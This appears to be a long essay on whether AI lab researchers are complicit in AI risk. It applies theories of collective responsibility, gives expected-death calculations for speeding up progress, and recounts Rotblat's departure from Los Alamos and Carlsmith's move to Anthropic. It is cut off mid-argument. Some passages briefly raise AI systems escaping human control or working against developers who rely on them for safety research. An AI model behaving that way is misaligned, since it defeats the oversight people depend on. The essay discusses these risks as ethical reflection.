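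Kutz's principle does not cover every harm that many people cause. Drivers damage the climate together, but none of them drives in order to help damage it. Kutz calls such harms unstructured. Levine gives the example of the Washington Beltway, a ring road where everyone drives too fast and at least one person dies each day. A single driver who slowed down would make the road slightly more dangerous. A race between AI companies is similar. A researcher at one lab shares a project with her colleagues but not with her rivals, so if the danger comes from the race rather than from what her own lab does, she is not complicit in it on Kutz's principle. People who share no harmful project can often join a project to prevent the harm, and Nefsky suggests that Kutz's reasoning might be extended to give them a reason to join.

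### Parfit's torturers and Kagan's chickens

In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom turns up the current on one victim until the victim is in agony. In a second version, each torturer turns a dial that raises the current for all thousand victims, by an amount too small for any of them to feel. The victims end up in just as much pain. As Sanchez summarises it, Parfit concludes that the second group acts no less wrongly than the first. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky asks who decides which acts belong to the set. A torturer whose turn of the dial adds nothing to the pain can say that the harmful set consists of the other 999 turns.

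Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that the excuse is usually false. He defends consequentialism, the view that results alone make acts right or wrong, so he can't condemn an act that changes nothing. One of his examples is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on the order, and one causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper doesn't know which of these customers she is. She has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which comes to one expected death, just as if the butcher had a chicken killed for her alone. In general:

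expected value of one act = (1/n) × (B + g/n) + ((n − 1)/n) × (g/n) = B/n + g/n

Here n people act, and one of them triggers the whole harm B (a negative number). Together the acts do a total good g, which Kagan divides equally among them. If the harm is larger than the good, each act does more harm than good on average, although most of the acts are harmless.

The formula doesn't apply if no single act triggers anything, as seems true of the torture machine. Kagan argues that even such cases contain triggers. If someone asks the victim after each turn of the dial how he feels, he will begin by saying he is fine and end by saying he is in agony, so at some turn his answer must change. Nefsky replied in 2011 that pain may be like a heap of sand, which has no particular grain that makes it a heap, so the victim's answer may change at a turn that made his pain no worse.

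Her reply is less of a threat to Kagan's argument when it is applied to AI. Pain has no sharp boundaries, but a catastrophe that kills everyone either happens or doesn't. If it happens because a model became capable enough, there was some level of capability that sufficed, and any improvement might be the one that reached it. Slack is a bigger problem for Kagan's argument. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that real supply chains absorb most small changes in demand through waste and surplus stock, so a shopper's chance of affecting the farm may be far below 1 in 25. AI development also has plenty of slack. A slightly better method brings nothing forward if a training run is waiting for a new data centre, or if a release is waiting for a launch date that executives chose months ago.

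Nefsky also objects to Kutz's account. He defines a person's part as the task she ought to perform if the group is to succeed. If a torturer's turn of the dial does nothing for the torture, it is hard to see how it can be her part in it. And if she accepts fifty dollars to turn the dial only because she has worked out that this will change nothing, she doesn't seem to intend to help torture anyone. Nefsky does not want to excuse the torturer. Nefsky thinks that any explanation of why such acts are wrong, including one that appeals to fairness or membership, must first show how they help to bring about the harm. Most researchers can't claim, as the torturer does, that their work changes nothing, because labs pay them for improvements that work.

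### Grading complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, whose definition of complicity requires a contribution that is at least potentially causal, are more interested in how blameworthy each contributor is. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for her contribution, how much she contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, combines these as follows:

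blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how voluntarily the person acted and on what she knew, or should have known, about her contribution and the wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but scores zero for responsibility, which makes the whole sum zero. Contribution depends on how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of events, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the person helped to plan the wrong or only went along with it. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution. A backup sniper who never fires makes a potentially essential one, because the first sniper might have missed.

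Oddly, when someone contributes little to a wrong, nearly all of her blame under the formula can come from shared purpose. Suppose, with invented scores, that a wrong has a badness of 100 and a fully responsible researcher's contribution is 0.001. The first part of the sum is then only 0.1. If she scores 5 for shared purpose, her total is 5.1. For people like the Dresden airmen, Lepora and Goodin therefore end up closer to Kutz than their insistence on causes suggests. The second part of the sum also leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

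A reviewer of *On complicity and compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs* admired the book but found the framework "a bit clunky", and expected some readers to think it too liberal or too consequentialist, since people who regard a regime or a trade as intolerable want a reason to refuse rather than a position on a scale. Lepora and Goodin set the threshold for complicity very low so that people notice early that they have something to justify. That threshold would include almost everyone at a frontier lab who knows what the company is doing. Calling a researcher complicit in this sense is therefore a mild accusation, and most of the argument will be about where she falls on the scale.

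### Three jobs in the same lab

Suppose a lab's leaders ignore a warning and release a model carelessly, and a criminal later uses it to attack a hospital network. One employee found a better pretraining method for the model. Another made it cheaper to run, so that the same chips could serve twice as many users. A third tested it for dangerous capabilities. On Lepora and Goodin's scheme, their scores might look like this:

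| | Pretraining researcher | Efficiency engineer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | High, since she knows what her method is for | High, if she could have foreseen who else gains from cheaper models | High, since she knows most about the dangers |
| Contribution to the careless release | Large, if her method gave the model its dangerous abilities | Modest, mainly by making the release more profitable | Little if she warned clearly, much if she played down a bad result |
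| Contribution to the attack | Real, but early in the chain and one of many | Larger, if the attacker couldn't have afforded the model before | Small, unless she missed something obvious |
| Shared purpose | Wants a stronger model | Wants many people to use it | Wants a release only if the model is safe |

None of the three shares the attacker's purpose. They differ in how far they share the company's purpose, and in which of the two wrongs they did most to help. The engineer's work can help both the attacker and the lab, though she may look the most innocent because she added nothing to what the model can do. Cost can determine how many copies of a model an attacker can run. It also affects the lab's own progress, because research agents run on the same kind of chips and a cheaper model lets the lab run more of them.

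Kutz would draw fewer distinctions. The lab can't responsibly release a model that nobody has tested, so its shared project requires testing. A tester who does this as her part in the project is a participant, like the researcher and the engineer, and she owes some response if the release goes badly. She may owe much less than they do, because her position was different.

On Kagan's approach, it doesn't matter that the tester belongs to the company. She does good if she finds faults that the company then fixes, because that makes harm less likely. But if her tests mostly give executives the confidence to release sooner, she may have made harm more likely, however careful she was. Gardner would also look for her contribution, but he counts some failures to prevent a wrong as contributions. A tester who kept quiet when she could easily have stopped the release might be an accomplice to it.

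Pauer-Studer's question seems the most useful one for the tester. She probably thinks of her job as keeping people safe. Whether that description is coherent depends on the company's rules. It is accurate if a bad result stops a release until someone fixes the problem. But if executives can overrule any result, and regularly do, her job is to record the danger rather than prevent it.

She may still be right to stay in such a job. Lepora and Goodin's book opens with a case from Lepora's work as a doctor. A young soldier in a war-torn country asked her after a medical talk whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her answer could protect his victims from infection, but she was also advising a man who was planning rape. Lepora and Goodin think that a person who is right to contribute to a wrong should still recognise that she contributed. A tester who can't prevent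 a release, but can make it less dangerous, is in a similar position. The pretraining researcher usually isn't, because her work makes the model more capable and doesn't make its release less harmful.

### Being complicit in a risk

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so a researcher in 2026 can't be complicit in one. If her company is doing something wrong now, the wrong is imposing a risk, which can be serious. A man who points a revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out.

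A sceptic would reply that the stranger is no worse off, and that if imposing risks were wrong, nobody could drive to work. The second point is correct, but it shows only that some risks are acceptable. Driving is acceptable because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and drivers must follow rules that others had a say in making. Frontier AI companies impose their risk on everyone, including people who will never use a model and never had a say. The benefits could be large and widely spread, but people with different views of AI disagree about whether the risk is small and whether the companies take reasonable precautions. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology can compare a careful lab to a careful driver.

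Kagan's argument has a gap. In a triggering case, most of the acts he condemns do a little good and trigger no harm. He concedes in a footnote that he hasn't fully explained what the condemnation amounts to, and he avoids calling such acts forbidden. Kutz's principle covers wrongs as well as harms, so employees who take part in a reckless gamble are accountable for it even if it goes well. It is less clear what they would then owe. Regret for deaths that never happened would be strange, but they might owe the public an honest account of the danger. Lepora and Goodin's definition of complicity also includes potential contributions, so the sniper in reserve is complicit in the assassination.

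Whether the researcher becomes more blameworthy if the gamble goes badly is an example of the problem of moral luck. A drunk driver who kills a child seems worse than one who drives the same way and, by chance, gets home safely. If luck makes no difference to blame, the researcher is already as blameworthy for today's work as she will ever be. If it does, she is risking greater guilt for herself as well as other people's lives.

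### What nine hours might cost

A simple sum shows how large a small share can be. Suppose one researcher brings advanced AI forward by 0.1 per cent of a year, which is just under nine hours. Suppose also that each year of haste adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, because there is less time to make the technology safe. Neither number is an estimate. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is:

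0.001 years × 0.01 per year × 8,200,000,000 people = 82,000

The same method applies to the good that AI might do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths through better medicine, then each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. By bringing it nine hours sooner, or about 0.001 of a year, the researcher prevents 0.001 × 6,000,000 = 6,000 deaths. On these numbers she does far more harm than good, but the result depends heavily on how much risk the haste adds.

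| Extinction risk that each year of haste adds | Expected deaths from nine hours | Expected lives saved by nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 82,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8,200 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 820 | 6,000 |

The two effects balance when a year of haste adds about 0.07 percentage points of extinction risk. If it adds a full percentage point, medicine can't save enough lives to offset the risk, because even if AI prevented every death, getting it nine hours sooner would save only 60,000 people. Counting years of life instead of lives probably makes haste look worse, since extinction would kill children along with everyone else, while most people who die in an ordinary year are old. But it could make haste look better if the new medicine gave people many more decades.

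People who disagree about capability work often disagree about the figure in the table's first column, which the arithmetic can't settle. The figure could even be negative if a careful lab getting ahead makes the whole field safer, because a researcher who speeds up that lab would then reduce the risk. Both the harm and the benefit could shrink to almost nothing if there is enough slack that saving nine hours in research rarely brings a release forward.

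The sum also treats an assumed one-in-100,000 chance that the researcher's work kills everyone as equal to 82,000 certain deaths. Some people think such a small chance should count for less than that. Others think extinction is worse than the deaths alone, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. The comparison with medicine also assumes that a death she helps to cause counts the same as a death she fails to prevent. Bernard Williams thought George could refuse to work on chemical weapons even if his refusal sped the work up, so he would not have accepted that assumption.

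Kutz would object to counting only the researcher's own nine hours. If a thousand colleagues each bring AI forward by the same amount, together they bring it forward by a year, which means 82 million expected deaths on the same assumptions. Her share of that total is 82,000. On Kutz's principle, she is also responsible for the whole year, because they brought it about together.

### Whether ideas count for more than headcount

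The figure of nine hours assumes that a thousand researchers save a year between them and that each contributes equally. The figure may be badly wrong if progress depends on a few ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing) has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models use.

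Outside researchers have tried to measure how fast methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models that took different tests on a single scale of capability, and then compares their scores with the computing used to train them. It finds that developers need around six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. With that rate, one can convert a saving in computing into time. A researcher whose method cuts the computing needed by a fifth has supplied:

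ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(6) = 0.22 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 0.125 years

That is about a month and a half of the whole field's progress in methods. If advanced AI arrived that much earlier, the calculation above would give about 10 million expected deaths instead of 82,000. By the same conversion, the researcher who saves nine hours has cut the computing needed by less than 0.2 per cent, which many people at a lab could plausibly do.

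The conversion depends on the rate of progress, estimates of which vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match earlier models falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with about 3 in an older study of the years 2012 to 2023. The researcher's method saves about 74 days if the factor is 3, but only 20 if it is 60. Larger training runs also drive progress, which further reduces the time saved.

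How soon someone else would have found the same method matters more than any of this. If another lab would have found it a week later, the researcher has made almost no difference to when advanced AI arrives, even though her idea was valuable. Her effect is large only if the idea would otherwise have stayed undiscovered for a long time, or if having it early led her colleagues to other ideas.

Some ideas matter more than others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits a huge gain, which grows with model size, to the Transformer, the network design that replaced the older LSTM in language models in 2017 and 2018. Another improvement came in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistake in how labs scaled up their models. If a handful of such ideas account for much of the progress, most researchers contribute far less than the average and a few contribute far more.

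A researcher who is just starting out doesn't know which group she will be in. Like Kagan's shopper, she has a small chance of a very large effect, so the average may be a fair guide to what she should expect. But the average is a poor guide for a researcher who has already had two or three ideas that every lab adopted. She can't claim that her share is small because the field is large, and her contribution is much closer to essential on Lepora and Goodin's scale.

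But even the best ideas need other people's work. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and an idea that nobody can test at scale may never reach a product. The engineers who run the experiments therefore share the responsibility, although few people remember their names. AI now does some of this work too. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's recent acceleration, and its researchers guessed that much of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. An engineer who makes the models used for research cheaper to run helps everyone in the company who is looking for important ideas, even if she never has one herself.

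## Joseph Rotblat and the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had years to think about their part in it, while the airmen over Dresden had only a few hours. For many of the scientists, the main reason to build the bomb was the fear that Nazi Germany would get it first. That reason was gone by the end of 1944, when the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme. But the scientists at Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, worked harder than ever. The physicist Joseph Rotblat seems to be the only one who left on moral grounds.

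Rotblat was a Pole working in Liverpool under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1989), he recalls that he thought of a bomb early in 1939 but put the idea aside. That August he asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on it. Wertenstein said that he would not do it himself, but that Rotblat had to make his own decision. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat proposed the research to Chadwick.

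Rotblat had talked himself into working on the bomb with an argument about deterrence, which he describes in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, he says he wanted the Allies to have a bomb only so that they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. He never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany. He later thought the argument foolish, because Hitler might well have ordered the destruction of London as his last act, whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

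Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and soon began to doubt that he should be there. The Americans were putting so much money and labour into the bomb, and still had so far to go, that he didn't see how Germany could build one during the war. In March, General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying. Rotblat writes in the later part of the essay, which the museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*, that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also warned him of an arms race between East and West. In October, Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

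Security officers responded by producing a thick file and accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file described meetings on dates when he could prove he was somewhere else. The chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who corresponded with Rotblat, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that officials threatened him with arrest if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues gave him a party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

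This story may be too simple. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports an argument by the biographer Andrew Brown that Rotblat's superiors partly pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with the British about foreign scientists who might take secrets home, and Chadwick had an interest in removing a Polish citizen from his team. In a comment on the same post, Stan Norris, a historian who has written about Groves, points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner. That fits what Rotblat told Bernstein, that he decided to leave because of the news about Germany rather than Groves's remark. Rotblat himself warned readers that he had left out personal matters and that they were not unimportant. But his argument for leaving can be good even if he had other motives.

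### Why the others stayed

Rotblat couldn't ask his colleagues why they stayed once he had announced his decision to leave, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were prepared to wait until the war was over, because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the fighting with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

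Those who stayed confirmed much of this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, testified at the 1954 hearing into Robert Oppenheimer's loyalty that he was unhappy to admit he had paid little attention to the moral questions during the war. "We had a job to do and a very hard one," he said, according to the edited transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, discussed its members' motives in a November 1945 speech to them, published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He mentioned fear of the enemy, which had worn off as victory came closer, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the belief that the world should know such weapons were possible. But he thought the underlying reason was "an organic necessity". He said scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and cannot stop such a thing.

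Several people who stayed gave a simpler explanation that Rotblat doesn't mention, which is that leaving hadn't occurred to them. The physicist Victor Weisskopf said the thought never crossed his mind, according to Word and Silence's collection of quotations, *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019). In the documentary *Day After Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist, recalls that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered. He thought the machinery had trapped them. Robert Wilson, who headed the research division, says in the same film that he can't understand why he didn't walk away, given everything he believed. He says that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had done it.

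But Rotblat had left Los Alamos more than four months before the German surrender. Glover valued refusals partly for the example they set, but the security officers made sure that Rotblat's refusal set no example. He did not publish his reasons until 1985.

Wilson did at least ask his colleagues why they were continuing. In early 1945 he called a meeting on the "impact of the gadget", as they called the bomb, although Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with security. Wilson recalls in the museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* that about twenty people came and that Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. The founding conference of the United Nations was due to open in April, and Oppenheimer argued that its members should know that atomic bombs were possible before they planned the peace. The scientists agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it. This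 was a new and serious reason to go on, but delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, and Wilson mentions no second meeting.

### When the reason for joining has gone

Rotblat's case for leaving rested on his long-held belief that it was wrong to build an atomic bomb without some special reason. When that reason lapsed, his objection was as strong as before and nothing outweighed it. Similarly, a driver may break the speed limit to get a dying man to hospital, but she can't keep speeding after she has dropped him off. Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos, judged himself by this standard in a 1981 BBC interview. He did not think he had been wrong to join, but he called it immoral that he forgot why he had joined and so never reconsidered when Germany was defeated.

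A scientist may have a second reason to stay after the first has lapsed. Bethe told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, that he did not regret his work. He thought the bomb had saved many lives, more of them Japanese than American, because the Americans would otherwise have kept firebombing Japanese cities for months. If he was right, a physicist who stayed after the German surrender was doing something worthwhile. Bethe also had a reason at the time, which was to help win the war. But he testified that he didn't start to think about the moral implications until the bomb fell, or a little before, so he can't have weighed them against the lives it might save when he decided to stay. He may have been right to stay without having good grounds for thinking so.

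Bethe took more care in deciding whether to work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he turned down Edward Teller's invitation to join the project after a long talk with Weisskopf convinced him that a war fought with such weapons would destroy what they were fighting for. He changed his mind and joined after the Korean War broke out in 1950, though he told the hearing that he still feared he had done the wrong thing. Right or wrong, he reconsidered his decision when the facts changed. Oppenheimer, by contrast, testified that by 1951 the design for a hydrogen bomb was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against making it. Elegance is a poor reason to build a weapon, and it still applies even if the weapon is no longer needed, because it has nothing to do with what the weapon is for.

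The obvious reply to Rotblat, that his leaving changed nothing, also undermines the case for staying. About 6,000 people lived at Los Alamos by 1944, and the laboratory tested the bomb less than seven months after he sailed. Bethe thought the bomb was inevitable, according to Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Hans Bethe*. But if Rotblat's work was too small to affect when the bomb was ready, it was also too small to save any lives in the Pacific.

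After leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But people who stayed did comparable things. Bethe advised the president and helped persuade the United States to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and officials probably listened to him partly because he had helped build the bomb. So Rotblat's later career doesn't prove that leaving was the more useful choice.

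A more practical objection is that nobody can do difficult work while asking every morning whether to go on with it. One remedy, from *Remembering Joseph Rotblat Born on This Day in 1908*, is for people to write down, ideally before starting a project, why they are joining and when they would want to leave, and to show the notes to somebody they trust. An AI researcher might write that she is joining a lab because it is more careful than its rivals, and that she will leave if its executives release a model that its own testers say is too dangerous.

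A researcher who sets conditions for leaving should choose ones she will be able to check. Norris writes that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news about Germany to keep the scientists working. Rotblat heard it early because Chadwick was well connected and trusted him. If a researcher plans to leave when a safety test goes badly, she needs to know that someone will show her the result.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

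James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, joined the project on the condition that, if the Americans were the first to get the bomb, he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, agreed.

In June 1945 James Franck gathered six colleagues in Chicago, among them Glenn Seaborg and Leo Szilard, to examine whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a government panel called the Interim Committee had just concluded that it should, and as soon as possible. In the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report, the seven scientists argued that the United States could keep the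 bomb to itself for only a few years, and that without effective international control an arms race would begin as soon as other countries learned of it. They added that a surprise attack would make it harder for other countries to trust an American proposal for such control. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

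Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the Secretary of War. Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had overlooked the lives that using the bomb might save. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, then reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Word and Silence quotes their conclusion that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that the advisers "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

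Szilard, who had helped start the project by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939, then drew up a petition to President Truman. In its final version, dated 17 July, he and 69 others at Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the detailed terms of surrender public and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities. Teller talked to Oppenheimer, who disapproved of the petition, and then declined to circulate it at Los Alamos. Teller wrote to Szilard that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience. Compton passed the petition to the army on 24 July, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly never saw it. The bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

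These insiders had expertise, a promise of access and a carefully argued case, but they got nothing they asked for. This counts against a common reason for staying in a dangerous project, that insiders can influence it. They raised the matter when the weapon was nearly ready and had to send their views through Compton and Groves, who disagreed with them. Raising it earlier might not have helped. The CERN Courier recounts that Bohr put the case for international control to Winston Churchill in 1944, who angrily rejected it. When Einstein then suggested approaching leading scientists in other countries directly, Bohr felt they should abide by the security rules.

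Szilard had told colleagues he expected his petition to have little effect, but he wanted a record that some scientists had objected. Scientists could sign such a document without thinking the work was wrong. Seaborg, who signed the Franck Report, still defended the decision to build the bomb decades later. In the Academy of Achievement's *Glenn Seaborg*, he says that young people who call it a mistake weren't alive when the scientists thought Hitler was winning the race.

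### Whether the air would catch fire

In the summer of 1942, Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release about 17.7 million electronvolts. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen. Hot gas loses energy as radiation, so the fire could spread only if:

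energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

The energy gains and losses both grow with the square of the air's density, so which is larger depends mainly on temperature. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even on extreme assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

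Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later disputed the story, and said that the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible rather than merely unlikely. But Compton's figure is interesting as a standard. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to:

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

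In 1942 someone might have accepted the risk of igniting the atmosphere to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. By the first test, in July 1945, Hitler was dead, so anyone who thought there was a real chance of ignition needed a different reason to take that risk.

A few physicists made this judgement on behalf of everyone alive. According to the documentary, Groves secretly arranged with the governor of New Mexico to evacuate the state in an emergency, but nobody consulted the rest of the world. The physicists were the right people to estimate the chance, but they had no special authority to decide how large a chance was acceptable, and wartime secrecy prevented anyone else from discussing it.

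They could also have made a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that American weapon designers got another fusion calculation badly wrong. They assumed one form of lithium would hardly react, and a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954 exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Suppose one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error. Then a proof that ignition is impossible meets Compton's standard only if the chance of ignition, given an error, is below 0.3 per cent.

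In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to make a similar calculation before they build systems smarter than people. He calls the probability of losing control of such systems the "Compton constant", and puts it above 90 per cent. But AI researchers have no equation like the one for nitrogen, so their figures, including Tegmark's, depend heavily on judgement. Other experts give far lower ones. Still, a researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 per cent is accepting a risk more than 3,000 times the one at which Compton said he would stop. She might reply that Compton could prevent the test, while her lab can't prevent its rivals from building the same thing. If so, the relevant number is how much her lab adds to the risk.

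### How far an AI lab resembles Los Alamos

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared his company to the Manhattan Project in a 2019 conversation with a *New York Times* reporter to illustrate the ambition he wanted. Critics of the labs use the same comparison as a warning. A defender of lab work can answer that AI is a general product that could cure diseases, not a weapon like the bomb, and that a careful lab might make a catastrophe less likely.

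This answer is partly right. The physicists could separate power stations and medical isotopes from bombs, and Rotblat did so when he moved into medicine. A pretraining researcher can't make that choice as easily, because the same model may help both a biologist and an attacker. But scientists at Los Alamos also argued that it was better for careful people to go first. Oppenheimer said one of their motives was the belief that no place had a better chance than the United States of developing atomic weapons without disaster. It is hard to say whether events proved them right. The arms race that Franck's committee predicted did follow, but the devastating nuclear war that Bethe had expected within perhaps ten years had not happened after fifty.

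Differences in secrecy and pay affect how easily a researcher can act on her doubts. Rotblat risked arrest if he explained himself. An AI researcher can usually resign in public or sign an open letter with colleagues, so she has less excuse for keeping quiet, though a contract may limit what she can reveal. But she may have more to lose financially, because the physicists held no equity in their project. A researcher with a large holding has a financial reason not to notice that her original reason for joining no longer applies.

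Los Alamos also had no competitor that could have finished the work instead. If its leading scientists had all left with Rotblat, there would probably have been no bomb in August 1945. If everyone left one AI company, its rivals would carry on, and some would hire the people who had left. AI researchers who refuse to do the work therefore have more effect if people at several companies refuse together. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also point to rivals in rejecting the idea of a new Manhattan Project. They argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a government racing to build superintelligence could not hide the effort, and that rival governments would try to sabotage it rather than let it win.

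On the other hand, the physicists could at least say that an elected government had asked them to build the bomb and would decide how to use it. An AI researcher at a private lab who leaves such decisions to others leaves them mainly to unelected executives.

An AI researcher's reason for joining is also less likely to lapse on a particular day. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and hardly anyone at Los Alamos stopped to reconsider even then. A researcher who joins to keep a careful company ahead of careless ones can see rivals' models as they come out, so she knows that the race is real. But no event like Germany's surrender will mark the end of the race, and her own company may become less careful so gradually that she never notices a moment to leave.

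## Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic: working for a company one thinks dangerous

Rotblat left the bomb project when his reason for building a bomb no longer held. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, joined Anthropic in November 2025 while explaining in public why its work might kill everyone. He came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI for nearly seven years. His new job was to help write the document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have.

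Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that fact. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which relies on either luck or help from AI systems. If developers are lucky, people will be able to control superintelligence without first making big scientific advances. Otherwise, developers must quickly get those advances from weaker AI systems that may be faulty or working against them.

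Writing Claude's values isn't capability work, since its main effect is not to make Claude able to do more. But the company that pays for it depends on capability work, so Carlsmith can ask whether his employer does harm and, separately, whether he would. These questions aren't separate in George's case, because he would have worked on the weapons himself.

### The company and the job

Carlsmith has some sympathy with the objection that better wording won't help if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document. But he thinks an AI system could also cause a disaster by following its instructions too literally, as King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for. The line between obeying and disobeying may also be blurred, and the wording may affect whether power-hungry people can misuse AI. He thinks the work suits him, and he wants to see how his ideas about safety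 hold up in a company that might use them.

Carlsmith concludes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can do work that outsiders can't easily do, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, showing rivals what careful testing looks like, and backing regulation with evidence from its own systems. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do this work, and that the benefits outweigh what the company adds to the AI race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would then be doing something else, perhaps something more useful. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good when that would cripple its business.

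His decision doesn't depend on that conclusion, because he thinks a person can do good inside a harmful company. In a footnote he describes an employee as, to a first approximation, strengthening whatever the institution already does. Her own work may push in a different direction, and may push harder. As a sum:

effect of taking a job = (boost to the company × the company's net effect) + separate effect of the work

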